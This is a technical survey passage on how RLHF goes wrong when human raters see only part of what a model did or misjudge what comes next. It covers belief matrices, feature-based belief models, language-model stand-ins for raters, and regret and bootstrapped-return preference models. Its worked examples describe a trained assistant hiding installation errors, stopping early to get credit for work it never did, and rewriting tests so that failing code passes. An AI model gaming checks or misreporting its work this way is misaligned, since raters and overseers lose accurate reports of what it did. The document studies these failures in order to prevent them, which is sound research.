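The first definition concerns only the effect on the rater, so a policy can meet it without intending to deceive. For the second, Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets their advisor for an hour each week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on the week's work would tell the advisor more about it, but would waste the meeting.

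They prove that if observations are deterministic and the truly best policy doesn't also look best to the rater, then the policy that RLHF selects, which does look best, must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any trajectory, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the apparent return minus the true return. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

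Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side increases. The left-hand side can increase only if Ē⁺ rises or Ē⁻ falls. A rise in Ē⁺ is deceptive inflation, because J_obs has also risen, and a fall in Ē⁻ is overjustification, because J has fallen.

In the table, when CUDA has a 50% chance, raters with 50% suspicion favour hiding errors, which raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5. When the chance is 10%, raters with 90% suspicion favour visible failures, which lowers the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a condition on the gap between a policy's apparent and true value. A worse policy can look best only if its gap exceeds the best policy's gap by at least the difference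 in their true values.

The theorem mostly classifies the ways training can go wrong once the best-looking policy and the best policy differ. It doesn't predict how often they differ or how much harm results. The classification is also looser than the names of its categories suggest, as a second example shows.

In this example, the assistant installs Python and then tries to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installation prints an error if it fails and nothing if it succeeds. The assistant can instead ask for a detailed log, which proves success but which the rater would rather not read. Installing Python is worth 1. A successful NumPy installation adds 5 with the default setting or 4 with a detailed log, and a failed one subtracts 1. With a 50% chance of success, the default setting has the highest average return at 3, compared with 2.5 for the detailed log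 and 1 for stopping after Python.

Suppose the log shows only that Python was installed. A trusting rater might be 90% sure that NumPy installed silently, and so value stopping after Python at 5.5. RLHF then trains the assistant to stop there and get credit for work it never did. A rater who gives silent success only a 10% chance values the same log at 1.5, and RLHF trains the assistant to produce the detailed log instead. The switch happens when the rater's probability of silent success is 30%. RLHF never favors the default setting, because stopping produces the same log as a silent success without the risk of an error message.

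Stopping after Python is plainly deceptive inflation, but it also meets the definition of overjustification, even though it gives the rater no information. The trusting rater slightly underestimates the default setting, by 0.25 on average, and never underestimates an assistant that stops. The definition requires only that stopping have the lower underestimation error and be truly worse, and both are the case.

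A policy can also hide events it didn't cause. In another of the paper's examples, an episode sometimes begins in a bad state. RLHF selects a policy that gives up a reward to keep the rater from finding out.

Raters cannot always prevent these failures by changing how they choose. Suppose outcomes b and c look identical, c is better, and the best action usually leads to c but occasionally to a third outcome, a, which looks different. Whatever rule the raters follow, their choices cannot separate b from c, so a standard learner gives both the same score. The learner then picks the action that always leads to b if that score is higher than a's, or the action that leads to a if it is lower. Either way, it misses the best action.

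### What a known belief matrix reveals

A learner given B no longer has to treat apparent returns as true ones. It starts with an initial guess at the reward of each state and adds up the rewards along each trajectory to get its return. Multiplying these returns by B gives the returns the rater would expect, and the choice formula turns those into predicted choices. The learner then adjusts the rewards until its predictions match the rater's choices.

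With unlimited data, the rater's choices determine B·G up to a constant, but they may not determine G. If the rater thinks two trajectories are equally likely, raising the return of one by 100 and lowering the other's by 100 leaves their average unchanged, so the rater makes the same choices. The set of all changes to G that average to zero for every observation is the kernel of B, or ker B.

Lang and colleagues also assume that a trajectory's return is the sum of the rewards of the states it passes through, which gives the learner more information. They write this as G = Γ·R, where R lists the rewards and Γ adds them up along each trajectory. The set of all returns that can arise this way is the image of Γ, written im Γ. This restriction helps because trajectories share states, so changing one state's reward changes the return of every trajectory that visits it, including some that the rater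 can recognise with certainty.

What remains unknown is the overlap of the two sets:

ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

The paper's second main theorem is that a set of returns fits all of the rater's choices if and only if it differs from the true returns by a member of this overlap plus a constant. If the overlap contains only zero, the learner can find the best policy. The earlier example of a rater with 25% confidence worked for a similar reason, since a single unknown, v, set the value of both possibilities.

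In the NumPy example, the ambiguity vanishes. Only one log has two explanations, the one that confirms Python and nothing else. The assistant can also try NumPy before Python, which always fails visibly. Comparing that failure with stopping at once shows that a failure costs 1. The rater can also recognise a failure after Python, which has a return of 0, so stopping after Python must have a return of 1. A rater who is 90% sure of silent success values the ambiguous log at 5.5. The learner can now solve

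0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × G(silent success) = 5.5

and finds that a silent success has a return of 6, which is correct.

The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the learner can infer only their average return, 11, from the rater's choices. The true return is 11 in both cases, but returns of −89 without suppression and 111 with it would fit the choices equally well. No other trajectory passes through either of these success states, so no other comparison can rule those returns out. A policy trained on them would suppress errors every time to get the return of 111, even though the learner's model of the rater is correct.

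A learner that uses a correct belief matrix can do worse than one that ignores beliefs. Suppose two actions look the same to the rater and are equally good, while a third looks different and is better. The standard learner gives the first two the same score and correctly chooses the third. A belief-aware learner may assign a very high return to one of the first two and a very low return to the other, since their average is unchanged, and so choose the wrong action. It needs a further rule for choosing among the returns that fit the feedback, or for acting cautiously when those returns imply different choices.

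Ambiguity can shrink when the rater's beliefs vary. In one example, two hidden states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time. After a short delay, the rater might think one state is 80% likely. After a longer delay, the rater might think both are equally likely. The learner then has two different weighted averages of the same two rewards, which is enough to work out both. The example assumes that the rater knows the policy and the environment well enough to draw the right conclusion from the delay.

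### Four toy tests

Lang and colleagues compared the standard learner with a belief-aware one on two versions of each installation task, with r set to 1. Each task had eight possible trajectories, which make 28 pairs. The rater was a formula, and the learners received the exact probability of each of its choices instead of a sample of choices. The belief-aware learner also received the correct B.

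| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief when the log shows only the first package | Standard learner | Belief-aware learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries CUDA, shows errors | Stops after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% silent success | Stops after Python | Uses the default setting (best) |
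| NumPy | 50% | 10% silent success | Asks for a detailed log | Uses the default setting (best) |

The standard learner never found the best policy, while the belief-aware learner found it in three of the four cases. Its success in both NumPy cases follows from the theory, since no ambiguity remains there. The same ambiguity remains in both CUDA cases, so its failure in one of them is also expected from the theory. It still found the best policy in the other, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. All ten training runs reached that policy, so something in the training procedure, perhaps its starting values, probably favoured a harmless solution.

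These tests show that the calculation works when its inputs are correct, but not whether anyone could obtain those inputs for real raters.

### Small errors in the belief matrix

In practice, a learner would have at best an approximate B. If the true B leaves no ambiguity and the error in the assumed matrix is small enough, Lang and colleagues prove that the inferred returns G̃ satisfy

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × XY(12XY² + 1)

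The bars measure the overall size of a list of returns, and ρ limits the size of the error in B. Y is the most that B can magnify any list of returns in im Γ. X becomes large when B shrinks some difference in returns almost to nothing, so that the rater's choices barely reflect it. The same bound applies to the error in the estimated value of any policy, and it approaches zero as ρ does.

The guarantee can be very weak for errors of realistic size. In one of the paper's examples, the rater gets a noisy signal about which of two actions the policy took and ends up two-thirds sure. Y is 1 and X is 9, so the last factor is 981. Even when ρ is 0.001, the formula allows an error 98% as large as the returns themselves. A sharper version of the theorem, which applies to simple cases like this one, lowers the limit to 1.8%.

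The actual error can be modest. If the learner in this example assumes the rater is 65% sure instead of two-thirds sure, it overestimates the difference between the two actions by 11%.

The requirement of zero ambiguity matters more than the looseness of the formula. The NumPy example meets this requirement, but the CUDA example doesn't. Where some ambiguity remains, even a perfect B can lead to a bad policy, so the theorem doesn't protect against small errors in B.

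### From eight trajectories to real tasks

The belief matrix B for the CUDA task has five rows and eight columns. An assistant that chooses among ten commands at each of 20 steps could produce 10²⁰ command sequences, and each would need at least one column. Lang and colleagues suggest that a system might learn B instead of someone writing it by hand. But the rater's choices depend on both B and G, so the system would face the familiar problem of separating beliefs from values.

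The learner also has to know what the rater saw. This is easy when a program produces the log and harder when the rater watches events in the physical world. The paper's theory covers some cases where the learner knows only how likely each observation was, including the noisy signal example.

The rater in the model is a single person with fixed values who calculates expected returns and chooses according to the formula. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't do this, but they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those they describe. This is a reasonable defence of their warning about standard RLHF, but not of the proposed correction, which depends on the model of the rater being accurate. The model also leaves out what happens after the rater's judgment, and *RLHS* (2025) treats raters' mistaken predictions of later consequences as a separate problem.

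Li and colleagues object that belief states specified by hand do not carry over to open-ended language tasks. They train a second model to read the full trajectory and expose deception, so they don't need to model the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré keep the belief model but agree that people don't hold probabilities over entire sequences of states, and that writing such beliefs down would be prohibitively difficult, so they describe beliefs about a smaller number of features instead.

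## Raters' beliefs about features, and language models as stand-ins for them

Someone reviewing a coding assistant's work might think, "The code works, and nothing looks odd." Lang and Forré represent such an impression as a list of feature strengths, which can stay short however long the trajectory gets.

### True features and believed features

The model consists of three lists of numbers:

- λ(τ) gives the true strength of each feature in trajectory τ.
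- ε(o) gives the strength that the rater attributes to each feature after seeing observation o.
- R gives the value that the rater places on one unit of each feature.

The true return of a trajectory is ⟨λ(τ), R⟩, where the angle brackets mean multiplying each feature's strength by its value and adding up the products. The judged return is ⟨ε(o), R⟩, which uses the strengths the rater believes the features have instead of their true strengths. Both returns use the same feature values R, so a rater can be wrong about what happened without valuing the features differently. The belief matrix is the special case with one feature for every possible trajectory.

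In the robot-hand case, the feature "the ball is grasped" had a true strength of 0 and a believed strength of 1. Lang and Forré's learner attributes the approval to the grasp that the raters believed took place, not to the hovering, so it learns that grasping is good.

The formula assumes that the features' values can be added together. If tampering bothers a rater only when the code is also broken, no single value for tampering will fit, and the list needs another feature for tampering combined with broken code.

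### The tampered tests

Suppose a rater cares about two features of a coding session. "The code works" is worth +3, and "the tests were tampered with" is worth −4. In one session the assistant fails to fix a bug and rewrites the tests so that they pass anyway. The true features are (0, 1), and the true return is −4. The rater sees only passing tests in the log, so they believe the features are (1, 0) and give the session a score of +3.

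If a learner attributes the value 3 to the actual behaviour, (0, 1), it assigns +3 to tampering, and a policy trained on that result will tamper. If it attributes the value to the believed behaviour, (1, 0), it correctly assigns 3 to working code and learns nothing about tampering.

In a second session, the log includes the assistant's change to a test file. The rater thinks the code works but that the assistant tampered with the tests, so the belief is (1, 1), and the score is −1. Since working code is worth 3, tampering must be worth −4. The learner can now lower the first session's value from 3 to −4 if it has the full record of that session and can recognise the tampering in it.

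The rater's belief about the second session doesn't have to be true. If the change to the test file was harmless and the rater mistook it for tampering, the score still shows how much the rater dislikes tampering, as long as the learner knows what the rater believed.

### When the beliefs are varied enough

A belief model is complete if the judged returns settle all the true returns. More exactly, any change to R that leaves every judged return the same must also leave every true return the same. If R can be any list of numbers, this means that the learner can build every true feature list by scaling and adding believed ones. In the example,

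(0, 1) = (1, 1) − (1, 0)

so the value of (0, 1) must be −1 − 3 = −4. With only the clean log, the learner has (1, 0) to work with, and no multiple of it gives (0, 1). Lang and Forré make the same point with a security vulnerability that the rater fails to detect. Its value is ambiguous until the learner gets one more observation.

Completeness therefore depends on raters sometimes thinking that the bad thing has happened. If raters never suspect tampering when they read the logs, their ratings won't reveal what they think of it, no matter how many are collected. A team could fill the gap by showing raters some sessions where the tampering is clearly visible, but that wouldn't help with a flaw that raters can't recognise even when they see it.

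A belief model can also be complete but nearly useless in practice. If the rater's strongest suspicion after reading any log is (1, 0.1), the learner must divide the difference between two scores by 0.1 to find the value of tampering. An error of 0.2 in that difference then becomes an error of 2 in the value.

The example also uses numerical scores, whereas RLHF mostly uses comparisons. Comparing the two sessions shows only that the second is worth 4 less than the first. That is enough to give tampering a value of −4, but the value of working code remains unknown because the rater thinks the code works in both sessions, so its value cancels out. Values of −10 for working code and −4 for tampering would fit the comparison equally well, and a policy trained on them would prefer tampering to working code. Adding a third session in which the rater thinks the code is broken and the tests are untouched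 would determine the value of working code. Lang and Forré acknowledge that their guarantee no longer holds when the learner has only comparisons.

### Covering the rater's beliefs with other features

So far the learner has used the rater's own list of features, but nobody has such a list for real raters. Lang and Forré show that the learner can use a different one. Call the learner's versions of the true and believed features λ̂ and ε̂. They cover the rater's if some list of values R̂ gives the right answer for both kinds of return:

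⟨λ̂(τ), R̂⟩ = ⟨λ(τ), R⟩ for every trajectory

⟨ε̂(o), R̂⟩ = ⟨ε(o), R⟩ for every observation

If the learner's belief model covers the rater's and is complete, any values that fit all the judged returns also give the correct true returns. This is because covering ensures that at least one list of values gives the correct judged and true returns. Any other list that fits the judgments differs from it only in ways that don't affect the judged returns, and completeness means that such differences don't affect the true returns either.

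One way to get covering is a linear translation, a single matrix Ψ that turns the learner's features into the rater's:

λ = Ψλ̂ and ε = Ψε̂

Suppose the learner distinguishes deleting tests from changing their expected answers, while the rater thinks of both as tampering. The translation adds the two strengths. Values of 3 for working code, −4 for deleted tests and −4 for changed answers then reproduce everything the rater cares about. The learner could also track features that don't matter to the rater, such as the length of the log, and give them a value of zero.

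The same matrix has to correctly translate both what the rater believed and what happened. If the two needed different matrices, values learned from the rater's judgments would not carry over to the true returns.

A longer list of features makes covering easier but completeness harder. In the example with three features, raters must sometimes suspect deleted tests and sometimes suspect changed answers. If they only ever suspect deletion, the learner finds the −4 for deleted tests but cannot determine the value of changed answers, even though the rater sees no difference between the two. With thousands of features, raters' beliefs must be correspondingly varied, or the learner must have some further rule for choosing among the values that fit.

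### Taking the features from a foundation model

Lang and Forré propose taking the features from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Such a model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called internal representations. Lang and Forré hope that a linear translation can turn these numbers into the features that people think in.

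Lang and Forré connect this hope to research on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal representation as a weighted sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features match ideas that people recognise. This gives some reason to expect a linear translation, but it doesn't establish the condition they need. A typical sparse autoencoder sets weak features to zero, which is not a linear step. And finding a feature for tampering in a model doesn't show that the same feature can represent a rater's false belief about tampering.

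The procedure has five steps.

1. Raters judge what they see of the policy's behaviour.
2. A foundation model reads each full trajectory. Its internal representation serves as λ̂, the features of what really happened.
3. A version of the model adapted to share the rater's beliefs processes what the rater saw. Its internal representation serves as ε̂.
4. The learner fits a linear reward probe to the judgments. The probe has one weight for each number in ε̂, and these weights are R̂.
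5. The learner applies the same weights to λ̂, which gives each full trajectory a score. The policy trains on these scores.

Lang and Forré suggest three ways to build the stand-in for the rater in step 3. Developers could show the same model only the observation. They could prompt or fine-tune it to adopt the rater's beliefs. Or they could use an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved before training finished, which would be less capable and so might miss more of what a person misses.

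A simpler variant has no separate stand-in. The reward model receives only what the rater saw when it is trained on the judgments, and the full trajectory when it scores the policy. In the example, it would learn to give 3 to the clean log and −1 to the log with the changed test file. If the full record of the first session also showed a changed test file, the model might lower that session's score. But full records also contain material that never appeared in its training, such as hidden commands, and the ratings don't determine how a large network will respond to that material. The linear probe offers more control because it keeps the representation fixed and learns only the weights.

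The reward model should also get the whole sequence the rater saw. Zolnouri and Cayci point out that a reward model that reads only the current observation can't distinguish histories that end in the same observation but deserve different rewards.

In earlier IRL methods, researchers had to write down the features or states, and often needed tasks with known goals to infer people's beliefs. In this proposal, the foundation model supplies both the features and the beliefs. This is the proposal's most original part, and it might allow learning from mistaken people to work beyond small grid worlds. The ratings alone still can't show that the beliefs are right, but a team could check them separately by asking some raters what they think happened and comparing their answers with the stand-in's representation.

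Lang and Forré describe ordinary RLHF in the same terms, as the case where the learner assumes that believed and true features are identical. Their framework also includes easy-to-hard generalisation, in which the learner trains only on tasks that people can judge correctly, then applies what it has learned to harder ones. People's beliefs about the easy tasks match the facts, so the learner doesn't need a stand-in, but these tasks must contain every feature that matters in the hard ones. For a feature like tampering, which is easy to show in plain view, this approach may be more practical than using a stand-in.

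### Can a model believe what the rater believes?

Lang and Forré call their proposal preliminary. They ran no experiments, so they tested neither the linear translation nor the stand-ins, and nobody yet knows whether raters' beliefs in a real task would be varied enough. No later study appears to have fitted a reward probe to a stand-in's representations and then applied it to full trajectories, but several are relevant to whether a model can represent someone else's mistaken view.

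The most encouraging evidence comes from false-belief stories, in which a character misses an event that the reader knows about. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 2024 experiments on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B in which linear probes could separately read the character's belief and the true state of the world from the models' activations. Changing the activations along the directions the probes found also changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that some components of LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that processes video, similarly represent another observer's beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read.

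This separation is also a problem for the proposal. A model may use one direction for "the tests were tampered with" and another for "the rater thinks the tests were tampered with." If the reward probe puts its weight on the direction for the rater's belief, it will not respond when the model reads a full trajectory and represents only the tampering itself. Prompting the model for the beliefs of a rater who had seen everything, and using that representation as λ̂, might fix this because both lists would then describe beliefs. The probing studies don't test this.

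The alternative is to make the stand-in treat the rater's belief as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied whether playing a character has this effect. They trained probes on a model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and measured how the model represented false claims the character would have believed, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light.

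With a system prompt, the model took on the character's identity in every test answer. Fine-tuning it on 300 answers in character made it sound even more like the character, but moved the mistaken claims only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. A more thorough method, which trains the model on the character's worldview and on descriptions of itself in character, moved them about 12% of the way. Internally, the model treated falsehoods that the characters would have believed as less false than ones they would have rejected, though still far from true.

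If raters' beliefs work the same way, a prompted stand-in could output that the code works while still representing it internally as broken. The reward probe reads the internal representation, so it would credit the rater's approval to broken code. But the historical characters' beliefs contradicted facts that the model had learned in training, so a false belief about one test file may be easier to induce, particularly if nothing in the input contradicts it.

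### Hidden information that leaks in

The tampered-tests example shows how much damage leaked information can do. The stand-in should represent the clean log as (1, 0). Suppose that a fraction a of the truth leaks in and it represents the log as (1 − a, a) instead. The second session is unaffected if the rater's belief there is correct. A learner that fits both scores exactly then infers these values:

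| Share of the truth that leaks in | Value of working code | Value of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | −4 |
| 20% | 5.33 | −6.33 |
| 50% | none fits | none fits |
| 70% | −9.25 | 8.25 |
| 100% | −4 | 3 |

A small leak exaggerates the values but keeps their signs. Once more than half of the truth leaks in, the learner concludes that the rater likes tampering and dislikes working code.

Language models playing a character often use information that the character lacks. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, gave models scenes in which, for example, a character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears where a mirror is hidden. Zhang paired each scene with another that had a different hidden fact, to correct for lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models, characters used information from speech they couldn't understand 67 percentage points more often than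 guessing would explain, and from speech they couldn't hear 72 points more often. Yet when asked whether the character understood the speech, ten of the models were each correct in at least 87% of the scenes. Asking a model what a rater knows is therefore a poor test of whether it can stand in for that rater.

Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely leaked, but some of them were sensitive to presentation. Changing the layout of the scene, the character description and other parts of the prompt all at once raised the leak rate from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures measure leaks in what the models wrote, so they aren't directly comparable to the leak in the table, which concerns internal representations.

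Giving the models only what the character could observe stopped the leak. This indirectly supports the first kind of stand-in and the simpler variant, since both use only the rater's observation. But Zhang's scenes came with a record of what each character could hear, see and understand. A developer usually knows which log a rater read but has no record of which parts the rater understood.

Limiting the model's input doesn't help when the rater sees the same material but lacks the model's ability to interpret it. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) tested six models instructed to answer questions as fifth-graders would. Real students averaged 69% correct, and the models scored between 96% and 99%. A stand-in this capable would detect the flaw in a proof that had convinced the rater, so its representation of the proof would not match the rater's belief.

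The remaining options are fine-tuning or a less capable model. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models without assistant training can reproduce false facts and faulty methods typical of real people, although they too have difficulty suppressing their knowledge when simulating someone less educated. It proposes adding a second model that estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and lets the first model use the fact with that probability. This could make the stand-in's answers more realistic, but Lang and Forré's method needs the stand-in's internal representations to be realistic.

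Using a different model as the stand-in creates another difficulty. The reward probe learns its weights on the stand-in's representation and then applies them to that of the model that reads the full trajectory, so corresponding numbers must mean the same thing in both. Further training can change that correspondence. Sturgeon and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, and found that the directions separating true from false statements had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58, where 1 means identical. The original probe still picked up the main change, so a shift of this size doesn't necessarily make a probe useless. Sturgeon and colleagues could also train a new probe for each model, because they had statements they knew to be true or false. A reward probe can't be retrained this way, because nobody has rated the full trajectories.

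## Raters' beliefs about what will happen next

A rater can see and understand everything a model has done and still be wrong about what will happen next. This matters whenever people judge unfinished work. The short video clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments often stopped in the middle of a task. Someone who looks at a coding assistant's work halfway through a rewrite may find that nothing runs yet and still prefer it to a tidy program that can't be developed any further.

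### Four ways to score a clip

A clip is a stretch of a trajectory that starts in state s₀, contains T actions and ends in state s_T. The four models below give each clip a score and put the difference between two clips' scores into the logistic formula. They differ in what the score includes.

V(s) is the total reward expected from state s onwards. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better or worse it is to take action a first. V is written V* when it is calculated for the best possible behaviour. In that case, the best action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative advantage.

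| Model | Score of a clip | Forecast behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) | None |
| Regret, or cumulative advantage | Σ A*(s_t, a_t) | The best possible continuation |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T) | Whatever the rater expects, right or wrong |
| Belief-based preference | Σ γᵗ A^π(s_t, a_t) | Continuation by a policy π that the rater imagines |

Models of rater preferences usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip. This ignores what raters expect to happen after the clip ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. In the other, the car starts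 out heading for a crash but escapes with a scrape, so it loses some reward. The first clip has the higher partial return, but most people would prefer the second.

Their alternative scores a clip by its regret, the amount by which its actions fall short of the best ones. When actions have certain outcomes, the negative of the regret simplifies to

score = partial return + V*(s_T) − V*(s₀)

so a clip gets credit for improving the situation. When outcomes are uncertain, the model judges the decision and ignores the luck. Buying a lottery ticket gets a poor score even if the ticket wins.

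Knox and colleagues tested this by having online participants compare clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid with roadblocks, coins and sheep. Participants learned the rules by driving the van themselves. After removing those who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip that had improved the van's position more. The regret model gave the choices people made a probability of roughly 57%, against 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing (average losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). So the forecast matters, though neither model predicts individual choices well.

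These participants knew how the van worked. The regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour, and Knox and colleagues accept that people with less expertise are less able to do so.

### The rater who thinks the edges wrap around

Reddy and colleagues studied how people act when they are wrong about the dynamics. Marklund and Van Roy show how the regret model fails when a rater makes the same mistake. In their example, a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid, and the rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right.

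In a version of their example with invented numbers, a robot starts in cell 2 of a row of six cells. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and cell 6 holds a treasure worth 10. In clip A, the robot takes one step left to cell 1, for a partial return of −1. In clip B, it takes two steps right to cell 4, for a partial return of −2.

The rater thinks that a robot in cell 1 can reach the treasure in one more step, so V(1) is 9. From cell 4 it needs two steps, so V(4) is 8. The bootstrapped returns are

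A: −1 + 9 = 8  B: −2 + 8 = 6

and the rater picks A 88% of the time. In reality the robot in cell 1 is five steps from the treasure, so A should score only 4.

A learner using the regret model correctly treats the edges as not wrapping, and it assumes that the rater does too. Going left then makes sense only if there is something valuable at the left end, so the learner puts a large reward there. A robot trained on that reward goes left and keeps pushing against the wall. Partial return does no better here, because it has to assign reward to the step left itself.

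A learner using bootstrapped return fits the reward function r and the value function V separately, and doesn't require V to follow from r and the real dynamics. V(1) can therefore include the rater's false hope about cell 1 while r stays correct. The learner then discards V and plans with r.

It can tell the two apart with other comparisons. Suppose one clip shows the robot stepping left and coming back, and another shows it stepping right and coming back. Both end in cell 2, so V(2) cancels out. The rater has no preference, since both clips take two steps. If the left end were valuable in itself, the rater would prefer the first clip.

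The same distinction matters when the rater's forecast is correct. A chess player who only wants to win will often prefer clips in which the program captures the opponent's queen. A learner that treats the capture as a reward may train a program to pursue queens even when that doesn't help it win. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which even slightly confusing means with ends leads to severe misalignment.

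### What the Alignment Theorem requires

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the separation works beyond this grid. Raters can express preferences between clips, but the AI system needs information about their preferences between lotteries over endless futures, where a lottery gives each possible future a probability. The proof uses two axioms to connect these two kinds of preference.

1. Reward representation. Some reward function r expresses the person's preferences between these lotteries, so that they prefer the one with the higher expected total reward.
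2. Alignment. The person has some picture of the future, made up of a policy and the dynamics of the world. They prefer clip h to clip h′ exactly when they would prefer the lottery that starts with h and continues according to this picture to the one that starts with h′ and continues in the same way.

By the Alignment Theorem, some pair (r, V) reproduces the person's preferences between clips through bootstrapped return if both axioms hold, and r expresses their preferences between futures in any such pair.

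The second axiom requires the person to have a picture of the future and to apply it consistently, but the picture doesn't have to be true. The proof shows why. Endless futures can have infinite total reward, so it measures each reward relative to an average:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − r̄

Here r̄ is the reward per step that the person expects in the long run. If the person's beliefs about the future are false, r̄ will be wrong, but by the same amount at every step. The error therefore shifts all futures equally and can't change their ranking. V contains the rest of the person's beliefs about the future.

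Adding such a constant to the reward for every step is harmless only when all futures have the same length. Knox and colleagues give the example of a robot that receives −1 for each step and so hurries to its goal. If 2 is added to every reward, the robot receives +1 for each step and avoids the goal to keep collecting it. This problem does not affect the theorem, because its futures never end, but a task that finishes then has to be treated as one that stays in its final state for ever.

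The person must also believe that what happens in a clip stops mattering in the long run. If they believe that one clip leads to a permanent gain and another to a permanent loss, there is no single average to subtract. Marklund and Van Roy can relax this condition by adding an invented state to the model, but V must still be finite, which excludes differences that accumulate forever. A rater might well think in terms of permanent gains and losses when judging an AI agent that can delete a company's only backups.

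Marklund and Van Roy's method separates beliefs from values without the tasks with known goals that Reddy and colleagues usually needed. Marklund and Van Roy attribute this to clips containing outcomes as well as actions, which lets raters partly judge whether their goals are being met. This only helps if raters see the outcomes correctly. If a rater mistakes a hidden failure for a success, the mistake is about something inside the clip, so the learner will include it in r. Marklund and Van Roy suggest combining their model with Lang and colleagues' treatment of partly hidden trajectories.

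### How much data the separation takes

The method worked in simulation, but it learned slowly. Marklund and Van Roy used a 5 × 5 grid with a reward of 1 in the top right corner and two simulated raters. One understood the walls, while the other thought the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. Each rater compared pairs of random three-step clips that ended in different cells. The learner recovered the same reward function from both raters, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 choices. That is about 300 choices for each of the only 50 numbers it had to learn, a reward and a value for each cell.

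Making the rater's forecasts two, four or eight times larger slowed learning considerably, because the reward inside the clip then had little effect on the rater's choices. Comparing only clips that ended in the same cell removed the forecast's effect and made learning faster.

The method also depends on how raters really choose. The next table shows whether, according to Marklund and Van Roy, a learner with unlimited data learns a reward that matches the rater's goals.

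| How the rater chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By regret | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return never does worse than the alternatives in the table, but neither it nor any other learner can correct the error in the middle row, where raters judge by regret. These raters compare each action with the one they believe is best. If they think the edges wrap, they approve of going left from cell 1 because they imagine the robot reaching the treasure, even when the clip shows it hitting the wall. We can't tell from the delivery-van study which row describes people with false beliefs, because its participants had learned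 the real rules. Finding out would take an experiment that gave raters wrong rules and then compared the models.

### Beliefs about what the AI system can do

A rater's forecast depends on who they expect to be acting as well as on how they think the world works. Dandekar and colleagues consider a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A perfect driver should take the cliff road. If a rater expects perfect driving and so prefers a clip of the car on the cliff road, but training produces only a decent driver, the car may go over the edge while copying the clip or afterwards. A rater who expects too little skill will prefer the longer road, which wastes time if the car could have driven the cliff road safely.

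Dandekar and colleagues' belief-based model replaces the best possible policy in the regret model with the one that the rater imagines. They ask which belief about this future system would be best for the rater to hold, and don't try to remove the belief afterwards. The ideal belief would lead the rater to give the preferences from which training produces the best policy it can, given the available pairs. They treat this ideal as a theoretical reference point and don't propose calculating it.

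They prove a limit on the harm from a wrong belief:

J(trained policy) ≥ J(ideal policy) − δ/(1 − γ)

J is a policy's expected return, and δ is the error in the rater's estimate of Q for one action in one state. With γ at 0.99, an error of 1 could lower J by as much as 100. If there are several errors, δ is the largest. The proof assumes clips of a single action, raters who never choose at random, a separate table entry for every state and training that fits every preference. The real loss can be much smaller, because an error does not lower J if the same action still looks best, and lowers it only a little if the policy rarely visits the state.

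The pattern was less consistent when those assumptions didn't hold. Dandekar and colleagues trained agents on a 7 × 7 grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff cells worth −200. The agents sometimes moved at random, and the simulated raters assumed a level of randomness that could be wrong. The table shows average returns.

| Randomness the rater assumes | Actual: 0% | Actual: 10% | Actual: 30% | Actual: 50% |
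|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

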